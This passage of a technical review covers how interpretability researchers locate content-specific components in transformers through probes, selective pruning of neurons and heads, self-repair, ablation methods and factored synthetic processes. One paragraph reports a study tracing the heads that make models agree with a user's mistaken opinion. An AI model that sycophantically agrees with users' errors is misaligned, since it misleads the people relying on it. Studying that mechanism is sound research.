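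Probes on the residual stream never performed best, but these results don't show that MLP blocks specialise in chemistry, because the probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, not chemistry from biology. The chemistry probes were also trained on synthetic requests and tested on questions from other datasets. A probe on the residual stream has access to more information, including patterns peculiar to the training data that may not hold in other datasets.

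*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports a smaller gap that fits this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for harmful content had a mean accuracy of 0.90 on attention outputs and 0.89 on the residual stream. On data unlike the training set, mean accuracy fell to 0.65 and 0.60.

The ranking reverses for properties of single words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that in the middle layers, probes identified a word's base form with 0.2 to 0.4 accuracy from attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream. Inflection was also easier to read from the stream, but by a smaller margin. This is probably because a token's embedding puts the word into the stream at the start, while attention mainly brings in information from other tokens. The stream therefore has an advantage for information already in the embedding, but a component's own output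 may be better for reading something it has just computed.

### Evidence from different languages

Language is a clearer content category than harmfulness, but the studies that compare components across languages mostly use other methods. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) used activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another, across 20 directed pairs of five languages. At each layer, patching MLP outputs had nearly the same effect for every pair, while the effect of patching attention outputs varied much more. The paper concludes that MLP blocks store facts independently of language, while attention directs information in ways that depend on the languages involved. It also finds that general and language-specific heads don't overlap, but this isn't additional evidence because the method used to select the heads guarantees it.

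Many components can also write along a direction that signals one language. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) took such directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-9B and measured how much each component wrote along them. For Japanese, attention in layer 23 contributed most to the direction found at layer 23. The largest contributions to the layer 29 direction came from layer 29 itself, but layer 23 and earlier MLP blocks also contributed notably. No single head dominated at layer 30. By contrast, two other studies report language-specific heads. *Focusing on Language* (2025) identifies them by scoring each head's importance to a language, and *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) does so by switching heads off.

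*Head Pursuit* (2025) scores heads by how well their outputs align with the directions for chosen words. Some heads align with groups of words, such as colours, numbers or names, that are much narrower than categories such as law or news. A head that aligns with numbers could be useful in all of these categories.

### Copying heads and answer domains

Another way to look for specialisation by domain is to measure what a head writes on prompts about different subjects. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, using prompts that state a falsehood the model can then repeat. One prompt redefines Australia's official language as Indonesian and then asks what the official language is, so the model can either copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". Each model received 10,000 prompts, all on facts it could recall.

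Earlier work had identified heads that push towards the true answer, including 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2. Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false word by ten raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274. However, the heads suppress copying whether the copied word is true or false. When Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statements with true ones, the same tenfold increase reduced GPT-2's correct answers to below 70%, whereas it should have done little harm if the heads responded only to falsehoods.

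Their gains in accuracy also depended on another source for the answer. With the tenfold increase, GPT-2 answered correctly in 71% of prompts where the subject's name contained the answer, but in only 23% of the rest.

To test whether domain matters, Campregher and colleagues sorted the prompts by the category of the subject and of the answer, such as location, language or organisation. They projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and measured how far it favoured the false answer over the true one. In GPT-2, changing the answer category altered the heads' contributions much more than changing the subject category. But the most influential heads each favoured the same answer, true or false, in every category, and only the strength of their effect varied.

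The division was sharper in Pythia-6.9B, where several heads had a strong effect in some categories and almost none in others. Head 24.5 favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true one when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was only 0.03 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search by average effect would have missed it.

The heads' weights only partly match these categories. Head 20.18 had little effect when the answer was an organisation, and its weights favour words for locations and languages. But head 21.7 mainly affected answers that were organisations, and its weights favour words for food, clothing and hobbies.

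These heads therefore adjust how much the model copies, depending on the kind of word that comes next, rather than handling all text on one subject. Since answer categories mattered more than subject categories, the pattern may reflect which words a head can easily make more or less likely. The greater specialisation in Pythia could come from something other than size, since the two models belong to different families and were tested on different sets of prompts. Campregher and colleagues call for tests on several model sizes within one family.

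### Readable without being used

A property that can be read from a head may also be handled by other parts of the model, and it may not affect the model's answer. In Mistral, Robbani trained a probe on head 11.16 to predict how a group would answer each survey question. Its predictions were 21 to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers were, but averaging other groups' real answers to the same question worked much better. Within a question, the probe's ranking of the groups had a correlation of only −0.05 to 0.07 with the true ranking, so it had mostly learned how people in general answer each question.

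To test whether the model used the group information, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer with their outputs for another group and measured whether the answers moved towards that group's real opinions. At layer 11, only race and ideology had an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, although the best head for ideology had scored just 0.30 on new groups. Education and income, with a score of 0.58, had no reliable effect at any layer. Patching head 11.16 alone never reliably moved the answers towards the other group's opinions. For race and religion, it moved them away from those opinions on average and did worse than patching a randomly chosen head in all 12 pairs of groups tested.

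These experiments had little effect to detect, because replacing the entire description of a person in the prompt changed the answers by less than 2% of their error. A patch at one layer can also miss information that several layers hold. The groups' arrangement changed once the prompt included a survey question, and the score for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.10. Even when measured with the question included, a type's score did not predict how much the model used it.

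Patching can also test whether a model uses the information that probes can read at individual tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied authorship in models before and after post-training. Probes could read authorship at the tokens of the text. But in OLMo 2, swapping the vectors at those tokens between the two versions had no effect at any layer. From layer 14 onwards, the vectors at tokens after the text carried the difference in behaviour.

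It is safer to find heads by their effect before testing what a probe can read from them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) first patched each head to find those that make a model agree with a user's mistaken opinion. It then trained probes on the most influential heads, which suggested that an early group carries the stated opinion and a separate group retrieves the answer. Ablating a small set of the early heads substantially reduced the agreement, but in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it the opinion was spread over a broader set of heads.

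## Removing heads and neurons to separate kinds of text

If a model uses separate components for code, removing them should worsen its predictions on code and leave its predictions on other text mostly unaffected. Probes can't test this, because a model may not use the information a probe detects. Pochinkov, who ran the 2022 similarity experiment on OPT, began testing it in 2023 by deleting neurons and heads. The resulting method, selective pruning, has since provided much of the evidence on whether different kinds of text depend on different components.

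### How selective pruning works

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, present the method as a form of machine unlearning, making a trained model lose an ability without retraining it from scratch. They choose a "forget" dataset, such as code, and a "retain" dataset, such as general text, then record how active every neuron is while the model processes about 100,000 tokens of each.

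The neurons can be MLP neurons, measured after the activation function, or attention neurons, which are the values inside a head before its output matrix is applied. Deleting a neuron means setting its input and output weights to zero.

Most neurons are close to zero on most tokens, so Pochinkov and Schoots treat zero as the resting value and measure a neuron's importance by how far it departs from zero. They use four measures: the share of tokens on which the activation is positive, the mean absolute activation, the root mean square, and the standard deviation. The first doesn't suit attention neurons, which have no activation function and take negative values as easily as positive ones. The score of neuron $n$ is then

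$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

where $I$ is the chosen measure and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose an MLP neuron has activations of 0, 2, 4 and 2 on four tokens of code, and 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 on four tokens of general text. Ignoring $\epsilon$, its scores are as follows.

| Importance measure | Code | General text | Score |
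|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive activations | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Mean absolute activation | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Root mean square | 2.45 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.17 | 8.2 |

Another neuron might have an activation of 6 on every code token and 5 on every general one. It is three times as active on code as the first neuron, but its score, based on mean absolute activation, is only 1.2, so it stays in the model. This is intended, because deleting it would probably harm the model's performance on both kinds of text.

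The score doesn't measure what a neuron writes to the stream. A neuron with mean absolute activations of 0.002 on code and 0.0001 on general text would also score about 20 if $\epsilon$ were small enough, although deleting it would change almost nothing. A high score is therefore only a reason to try removing a neuron, and the evidence is how much accuracy drops when it is removed.

In the main experiments, Pochinkov and Schoots delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, measure next-token accuracy on both datasets, and recompute the scores in the pruned model. They repeat this for 50 steps, until no neurons are left. They recompute the scores because other neurons may compensate for the deleted ones. In OPT-1.3B, deleting the same fraction in a single step did slightly better at first, but the difference was about as large as chance could explain. With heavy single-step pruning, though,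 accuracy on code sometimes rose as more neurons were deleted.

As a baseline, they delete the same number of neurons at random. Without it, a difference between code and general text could just mean that deleting any neurons harms performance on one more than the other.

### The first results, from OPT and Galactica

Pochinkov's 2023 experiments used OPT and Galactica, a family of models that Meta trained for scientific work. The models ranged from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Pochinkov mainly compared code with general text from the Pile, and also made a harder comparison between Python and code in many languages.

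Pochinkov summarised each pruning run by plotting accuracy on one dataset against accuracy on the other, each as a fraction of its starting value. If both fall in proportion, the plot is a straight diagonal line. If the model loses its accuracy on code before its accuracy on general text falls, the line bends towards a corner. Pochinkov scaled the area under the line so that the diagonal gives 1 and complete separation gives 0 or 2, depending on which accuracy falls first. The separability percentage is $100 \times |1 - \text{area}|$, so an area of 1.7 means 70%.

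Separability between code and general text was about 65 to 75% in the larger models and 45 to 65% in the smaller ones. Python was much harder to separate from other code, at under 10% in the smallest models and 25 to 35% in the largest.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they measure distance from the diagonal rather than from the result of random pruning. The area also covers the whole run, including the part where the model can barely predict either kind of text, and that part is weak evidence of how the intact model works. However, the general text still contained some code, which probably lowered the scores.

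Deleting MLP neurons separated code from general text better than deleting attention neurons did. Pochinkov concluded tentatively that heads are general and MLP blocks are more specific to a task, but warned that this hypothesis was particularly likely to be wrong. Judging by their scores, attention neurons also looked more general in early layers than in late ones. The experiments did not change the query and key matrices. Deleting an attention neuron removes part of what a head copies but doesn't directly change where the head attends, so the results can't show whether attention patterns are general.

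### MLP neurons compared with attention neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots added Pythia models and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, and took text labelled as coming from GitHub out of the general dataset. In OPT-6.7B, deleting MLP neurons had reduced accuracy on code by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, had risen 64-fold on code by the time it had doubled on general text.

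To compare the two kinds of neuron, they took the largest gap between the two drops in accuracy at any of the 50 steps. For example, a drop of 80 on code and 20 on general text is a gap of 60.

| Model | Gap from deleting MLP neurons | Gap from deleting attention neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | 31.2 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | 10.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | −0.4 |
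| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.8 |

MLP neurons clearly did better in three of the four models. Pochinkov and Schoots write that MLP neurons were also marginally more effective in Pythia, but attention neurons are ahead by 0.4 in these figures. Their claim matches another set of their results, 38.7 for MLP neurons and 37.4 for attention neurons. Those results used only 20 steps and a different measure of accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten guesses and skips the 50 most common tokens. Both differences are too small to show that either kind of neuron is more effective.

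The comparison isn't entirely fair to attention. Each step deletes 2% of the neurons of one kind, but these models have four MLP neurons for every attention neuron, so there are more MLP neurons to pick extreme cases from. The activation function also acts on each MLP neuron separately, which encourages the model to learn meaningful distinctions on single neurons. No such function acts on attention neurons, so one could rotate the 64 coordinates inside a head and undo the rotation in the output matrix without changing the model's behaviour. A head might therefore separate code from other text along directions that don't match any single attention neuron.

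The ranking of methods also changed when Pochinkov and Schoots reversed the task and tried to remove general text while keeping code. Choosing which MLP neurons to delete by their mean absolute activation was no longer the best method, and some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than choosing at random.

### Is dropout the reason?

Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes MLP neurons specialise. Dropout sets a random fraction of activations to zero at each training step, so a network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa were trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 and Pythia with none. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a network that has to work with random activations missing might spread each ability over many neurons.

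The explanation fits the paper's own figures only loosely. OPT and Galactica had the same dropout rate, but the advantage of MLP neurons was 31.2 points in OPT and 10.7 in Galactica, so something else must account for the 20-point difference. One candidate is the activation function, since OPT uses ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for any negative input, and Galactica uses the smoother GELU. Galactica also has no bias terms, and the two families had different training data.

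Pythia's gap was 6.2 points lower than Galactica's for MLP neurons but 4.9 points higher for attention neurons. Dropout in the MLP blocks might explain the lower figure, but it doesn't obviously explain why Pythia's attention neurons separated code better.

The comparison with RoBERTa supports the idea more strongly, because RoBERTa also uses GELU and has biases, yet its MLP gap was 12.1 points higher than Pythia's. But RoBERTa is also a quarter of Pythia's size and had a different training task. Pythia is the only model trained without dropout, so any of its other peculiarities could produce the pattern. A proper test would train two copies of one model that differ only in dropout and prune both.

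### Whole heads and rotated heads

Removing whole heads separated code from general text much less well than removing individual neurons did. Pochinkov and Schoots scored each head by the mean or median importance of its neurons and deleted the highest-scoring heads. The table gives the largest gaps over 20 steps, measured by top-ten accuracy.

| Units deleted | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B |
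|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 65.6 | 65.6 | 38.7 |
| Attention neurons | 37.6 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| Whole heads | 15.1 | 15.1 | 18.9 |

(OPT and Galactica have identical figures in two of the three rows, which may be a copying error.)

Heads were expected to do somewhat worse, because any set of heads is also a set of attention neurons. With perfect selection, removing single neurons could never do worse than removing the same number grouped into heads. But removing heads produced only 40 to 51% of the gap that removing single attention neurons did. The size of this difference suggests that neurons favouring code sit in the same heads as neurons favouring other text. For example, if half of a head's neurons have an importance of 4 on code and 1 on general text, and the other half have the reverse, the head averages 2.5 on both and scores 1.

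However, averaging the activations of a head's neurons is a crude way to judge the head, because it ignores how strongly the output matrix weights each neuron. Choosing heads by how much damage removing them causes might find better ones.

Pochinkov and Schoots also tested whether attention neurons were simply the wrong coordinates. For each head they computed the singular value decomposition $W_O W_V = U \Sigma V^{\top}$ and replaced the two matrices with

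$$W_V' = \sqrt{\Sigma}\, V^{\top}, \qquad W_O' = U \sqrt{\Sigma}$$

The product is the same, so the head's behaviour doesn't change. OPT-1.3B's accuracy on code went from 70.457% to 70.456%. But each attention neuron now corresponds to one singular direction of the head. Pruning these new neurons worked no better than pruning the original ones, and may have worked slightly worse.

After a similar result in 2023, Pochinkov suspected that models might already compute along their original neurons. The null result is only weak evidence for this. As Pochinkov also noted, when several singular values are nearly equal, a little noise can rotate their directions among one another, so the decomposition may miss a better set. The decomposition also doesn't use the text, so there is no particular reason to expect its directions to separate code from anything else.

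### Many kinds of text in Mistral 7B

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) compared many categories of text with one another, rather than only code with everything else. They used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, and their categories included most of the Pile's named sources. For each category, they deleted MLP neurons until next-token accuracy on it fell by about 20%, then measured accuracy on all the others. The number of neurons they deleted varied widely between categories and averaged 3.4% of the total.

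The table gives some of the results, as percentages of the original accuracy. Each column shows the effects of removing one category. StackExchange is a group of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming. FreeLaw contains court opinions, PubMed Central contains medical papers, and EuroParl contains proceedings of the European Parliament.

| Accuracy on | GitHub removed | StackExchange removed | FreeLaw removed | PubMed Central removed | PhilPapers removed |
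|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 79 | 79 | 98 | 96 | 96 |
| StackExchange | 88 | 77 | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| FreeLaw | 96 | 94 | 78 | 95 | 92 |
| PubMed Central | 96 | 93 | 100 | 79 | 96 |
| PhilPapers | 97 | 95 | 98 | 94 | 78 |
| EuroParl | 99 | 97 | 99 | 96 | 44 |

Code and law separate well. Removing the heads and neurons for GitHub left 96% of the accuracy on court opinions, and removing those for court opinions left 98% of the accuracy on GitHub. Related categories share more, and not always equally. Removing the StackExchange heads and neurons lowered accuracy on GitHub as much as removing the GitHub ones did, but removing the GitHub ones lowered accuracy on StackExchange only about half as much as removing the StackExchange ones did.

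The neurons for a category of text may handle its form rather than its subject. After Pochinkov and colleagues deleted Mistral's neurons for court opinions, its score on multiple-choice questions about professional law stayed at 100% of its original value. Those neurons may have dealt with the citations and stock phrases of court documents more than with legal knowledge. However, deleting the neurons for PubMed Central lowered the score on professional medicine to 65% of its original value.

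Pruning aimed at philosophy papers from PhilPapers damaged performance on EuroParl far more than on philosophy. It also damaged EuroParl more than pruning aimed at EuroParl itself, which left 78%. EuroParl is multilingual, so one possible cause is that some of the philosophy papers are not in English and the pruning deleted neurons for other languages. The study doesn't test this.

Pochinkov and colleagues also selected neurons in a copy of Mistral with random weights, which has learned nothing. For each pair of categories, they computed the share of one category's selected neurons that the other category shared:

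$$\frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{|N_i|}$$

If they picked the top 1% for each category and the choices were unrelated, this share would average 1%. The overlaps in the random network correlated with those in the trained one. Training lowered the overlap between most categories, especially dissimilar ones, but the overlap between related categories, such as the two PubMed collections, stayed the same or rose.

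A network with random weights can have "code neurons" because code and other text give it different inputs. Each MLP neuron responds to one direction, and if that direction happens to be close to the vectors for brackets and semicolons, the neuron will be more active on code. A neuron's preference for a category is therefore not enough to show that training made it specialise, so trained networks need to be compared with random ones.

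Pochinkov and colleagues read the resemblance as evidence for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network's random starting weights already contain a small subnetwork that can learn the task. But they used new random weights, not the ones Mistral started training with, so the resemblance can't come from particular neurons that survived training. Similarity between the texts is a simpler explanation.

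### Groups of MLP neurons

To test whether neurons that serve the same category form groups, Pochinkov and colleagues split each of Mistral's MLP blocks into 128 equal-sized clusters of neurons with similar input weights. The neurons they had selected for a category were more concentrated in certain clusters than they were in the random network, most clearly in the early and late layers. In the middle layers, a neuron's cluster was less predictive of which category it served.

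*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* applied a clustering method to T5. The method comes from earlier work on turning ordinary models into mixtures of experts, in which each MLP block consists of several smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process a token. The paper also studied Switch Transformer, which has separate experts from the start. It tested 576 narrow functions: telling apart two senses of a word (529), recognising true facts of a given type (39), and performing a language task such as judging sentiment (8). For each function, it selected the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activations best predicted the right answer.

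If these neurons were scattered at random, every expert would have about the same share. T5 had 16 experts per layer, and the table gives the percentage of its experts that had significantly more neurons for a type of function than expected by chance ($p < 0.001$).

| How the researchers grouped T5's neurons | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, clusters of similar neurons | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
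| Trained model, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Random weights, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The test counts too many groups as experts when a few neurons serve many functions, because any group containing such neurons stands out. That explains why even random groups pass so often in the trained model. The clusters improve only slightly on random groups for word senses, but much more for facts and tasks.

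They then added random noise to experts in T5's last four layers. Adding noise to the 10% of those experts that best predicted the answers on four tasks (about 3% of all the experts in the model) lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 points, to about the level of guessing. Above 6%, adding noise to whole experts did more harm than adding it to the same number of neurons chosen individually. The researchers conclude that the neurons in an expert work together.

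This experiment has no equivalent of the retain dataset. Accuracy also fell on five tasks that the researchers did not use to choose the experts, so the experts may be needed for language tasks in general. The effects were small in Switch Transformer, where the researchers restricted the router and then fine-tuned the model. The average score on seven tasks was 73.2 for the original model, 72.8 when it used only experts without the relevant function, and 74.5 when it used only experts with it.

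The groups form early in training. In T5 and Switch Transformer, the experts best at each function were largely fixed after about 15% of training, but the best single neurons were not until about 75%. None of these functions is a content category like code or law. The study also doesn't cover attention, so it can't show whether MLP neurons form clearer groups than heads do.

### When pruning breaks the whole model

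Selective pruning has worked less reliably on newer models. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, used it as a baseline on Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They tried to remove either Python coding or school-level mathematics while keeping the other. Pruning could remove mathematics and keep coding, but when they tried the reverse, the models produced nonsense even after losing only 0.01% of their MLP neurons.

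Li and colleagues think the two skills share neurons, and they found two neurons in Gemma-2B that were highly active on programming keywords but also responded to numbers. But sharing alone doesn't seem enough to explain the collapse. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, so 0.01% is about 46 neurons, which seems too few to hold all the model's knowledge of both subjects.

Another explanation is that pruning removed a few neurons that the whole model depends on. Pochinkov and Schoots saw this in Llama 2 7B when they tried to remove toxic language. Deleting 0.5% of MLP neurons and 0.5% of attention neurons reduced the share of toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero and barely changed the score on a general exam (33.6 to 33.0). When they deleted the same percentages again, the exam score fell to zero and perplexity rose above 100,000. Deleting only attention neurons didn't cause a collapse.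 They suspect that the MLP neurons responsible had very large activations and affected layer normalisation. Someone who measured only the loss on code could easily mistake such neurons for specialised ones.

Li and colleagues proposed two alternatives to deletion. One, Neuron Adjust, leaves a neuron alone unless its input looks more typical of the skill to be forgotten, and then usually shifts it towards values typical of the skill to be kept. In tests on seven languages, the method worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but forgetting German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged at least one other language considerably.

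Key Space Detection looks at all the neurons of an MLP block together. It draws a box around the activation vectors that occur when the model uses a skill, and makes the model refuse to answer whenever a new vector falls inside the box. For most skills, performance fell by more than 80% on the target and less than 10% on everything else. (These are the best of three runs.)

This success is evidence that combinations of neurons distinguish skills better than single neurons do. In Llama-3-8B, the average activation vectors for mathematics and coding were close to orthogonal in most layers. But these vectors have one coordinate per MLP neuron, so their orthogonality doesn't imply that the block writes the two skills into orthogonal directions of the residual stream. The method also acts as a detector that blocks the answer, so it can succeed even if the same neurons carry out both skills, as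 long as their pattern of activity differs.

### How self-repair hides what a head does

Later components often compensate for a deleted one, an effect known as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount by which its own output raises the logit of the correct next token. If nothing compensated for the head, replacing its output would lower the correct logit by exactly the lost direct effect, so they define

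$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. For example, suppose a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it and the correct logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and an ablation test would show less than half of what the head contributes directly.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated, so removing a head that had been helping improved the prediction.

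Part of the cause is layer normalisation. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the final vector shorter. Normalisation then divides by a smaller scale, which raises every remaining contribution. With $S$ as the scale before the ablation and $S'$ as the scale after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

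If the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, even though no later head or MLP block has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation could account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

MLP neurons contribute too. Some normally write in the opposite direction to a head's output, as the erasing heads in GELU-4L do, and stop when that output disappears. Only a few neurons account for most of this effect in any one prompt, but different prompts involve different neurons.

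Self-repair can distort a comparison between categories as well as weaken it. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on both code and news, and other components restore 0.4 on news but nothing on code, ablation will show effects of 0.1 on news and 0.5 on code, making the head look five times as important for code. Self-repair could also exaggerate the difference between attention and MLP neurons, if the rest of the model compensates more fully for lost attention outputs than for lost MLP outputs. Selective pruning limits the problem by deleting many neurons at once and recomputing the scores, so it can then remove replacements that are especially active on the same text, though not those that serve all kinds of text.

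### What to put in a neuron's place

The results of ablation also depend on what replaces the deleted activation. Setting it to zero is simplest, and zero is close to the usual value of most neurons. But if a neuron stays near 5 whatever the text, setting it to zero shifts the residual stream by about the same amount at every token, which harms predictions even though the neuron carried almost no information. Replacing the activation with its mean avoids this. The mean is a poor choice for a neuron that switches between −2 and 2, because its mean of 0 is a value it never takes.

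In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared these choices with what they call peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value, and resampling, which uses values from an unrelated input. They tested each method on three random selections of attention neurons. The table gives prediction accuracy after ablating half of the attention neurons.

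| Replacement value | OPT-1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Resampled from random tokens | 27.5% | 26.1% | 24.8% |

Using the most common value worked slightly better than using the mean or zero, though in OPT and RoBERTa the differences were about as large as the variation between random selections. Resampling, which uses values from random tokens, was far more harmful. In OPT, ablating half of the neurons lowered performance by 27.5 points with resampling and 10.5 with the most common value. Both methods remove the neurons' information, so the extra 17 points come from the misleading values that the unrelated text supplies.

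Setting half of all attention neurons to zero left OPT with 76% of its original accuracy and Mistral with 80%. Attention outputs therefore contain a lot of redundancy, which makes it harder to find neurons that are needed for only one category of text.

Resampling isn't always the worst choice for a single head. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one late head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. Zeroing the head's output reduced the normalisation scale, and so triggered the normalisation form of self-repair, on all of these tokens. Replacing the output with its mean did so on 99% of them, and resampling it did so on 91%.

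Pochinkov and Schoots set deleted neurons to zero when they compared MLP and attention neurons. This could put attention neurons at a disadvantage, since a minority of them have a baseline activation other than zero, and setting those to zero would harm performance on all kinds of text. They also tried correcting for each neuron's mean activation on the retain dataset. This correction didn't work well in early tests on attention neurons, so a simple shift in the mean probably isn't why attention neurons separated code less cleanly.

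## Training models in which the right division is known or imposed

Pruning and probing experiments on language models are hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance how the model should divide its work. If removing whole heads fails to separate code from other text, the model may have no separate parts for code, or heads may be the wrong units to remove. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model on artificial data from several independent processes, so that they know exactly what the model has to keep track of.

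*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, takes this approach and finds that its models store independent processes in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, but that the same heads can update several of these subspaces.

### Factored sequence processes

A factored sequence process consists of several small random processes, called factors, that run in parallel. Each factor has a hidden state that changes at every step and emits a symbol that depends on this state. The generator then combines the symbols into one token.

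*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses five processes as its factors. Three of them have three possible symbols and two have four, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, each with its own token. The model receives only the token's number, which doesn't reveal the five symbols it stands for, so the model has to infer from the sequences that there are five processes.

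To predict the next token as well as possible, a model needs an estimate of the hidden states. If $\eta$ is the estimate so far, written as a row vector, the estimate after token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ describes how the hidden states change when the generator emits $x$, and the denominator keeps the estimate's total at one. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, had already found that a linear map can recover such estimates from the residual stream, even when they form a complicated fractal.

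With several factors, a model can store the estimate jointly or as a separate estimate for each factor. For example, two independent on/off switches have four joint states, and a general estimate needs three numbers, since the fourth probability follows from the others. But if learning about one switch would not change the estimate of the other, two numbers are enough, the probability that each is on. In the five-factor process, the joint estimate needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while separate estimates need two dimensions per factor, or ten in total.

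The separate estimates lose no information if $T^{(x)}$ is a product of one operator per factor, because an estimate that splits into five independent parts before a token then still does so after it. Factors can even influence one another's symbols, as long as they evolve independently given the token. The model could store the ten numbers along any ten independent directions, but orthogonal subspaces let a component update one factor without disturbing the others.

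Training produced something close to this. In a four-layer model with a 120-dimensional residual stream, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance before training, and 11 did afterwards. A joint representation would need 135 dimensions, more than this model has, so a model with a 480-dimensional stream is a better test. It had plenty of room for a joint representation but still learned the factored one.

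To locate each factor's subspace, Shai and colleagues varied that factor's symbols while holding the other four factors fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces summed to 14, while the combined data had 12 dimensions. These totals would be equal if the subspaces were exactly orthogonal, so the subspaces overlap slightly.

The separation was already in the token embeddings, before any head or MLP block had run. The trained embedding matrix had about 12 substantial singular values, two for each factor with three symbols and three for each factor with four. Recurrent networks, which have no attention heads, also learned factored representations in many cases, though often less cleanly. So finding orthogonal subspaces doesn't show that different components created them.

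Models tend towards factoring even when it makes them less accurate. In one experiment, a random token sometimes replaced the real one. A random token carries no information about any factor, and the model can't distinguish random tokens from real ones, so its estimates of the factors should become correlated, which separate estimates can't capture. The models' representations nevertheless fell to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when the noise was low and slowly expanded when it was high.

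All five factors affect every token, whereas content categories rarely overlap, since a passage is usually either code or a court opinion. A closer match in real text would be a passage's language and topic, which can vary independently. Shai and colleagues expect large language models to be under even more pressure to factor, because the number of joint states grows so fast, but their experiments cover only synthetic data.

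### Three ways for two heads to update two factors

To update its estimate of a factor, an attention block has to bring in information from earlier tokens, with a particular weight on each. The heads' outputs are then added together, so only the total matters. Suppose head $h$ at position $i$ attends to token $j$ with weight $A^h_{ij}$, and its value and output matrices multiply the information about factor $f$ by a gain $c_{h,f}$. The total weight for that factor is

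$$E_f(i,j) = \sum_h c_{h,f}\, A^h_{ij}$$

This is the simplest case of what *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* calls effective subspace attention. This quantity combines attention patterns with the value and output matrices to show what all the heads together do for one subspace.

Suppose factor A needs a weight of 3 on the most recent token and 1 on the one before it, while factor B needs a weight of 1 on each. Two heads can supply these weights in any of the following ways.

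| Arrangement | Head 1's attention (recent, older) | Head 1's gains (A, B) | Head 2's attention (recent, older) | Head 2's gains (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head has its own factor | 0.75, 0.25 | 4, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 2 |
| Both heads combine for A | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |
| Both heads serve both factors | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the second row, for example, head 1 gives A weights of 2 and 0, and head 2 adds 1 and 1, for a total of 3 and 1. All three arrangements add the same vector to the stream, so they have the same loss. Many other arrangements do too, because the two heads have six adjustable numbers (one attention split and two gains each) and only four weights to match.

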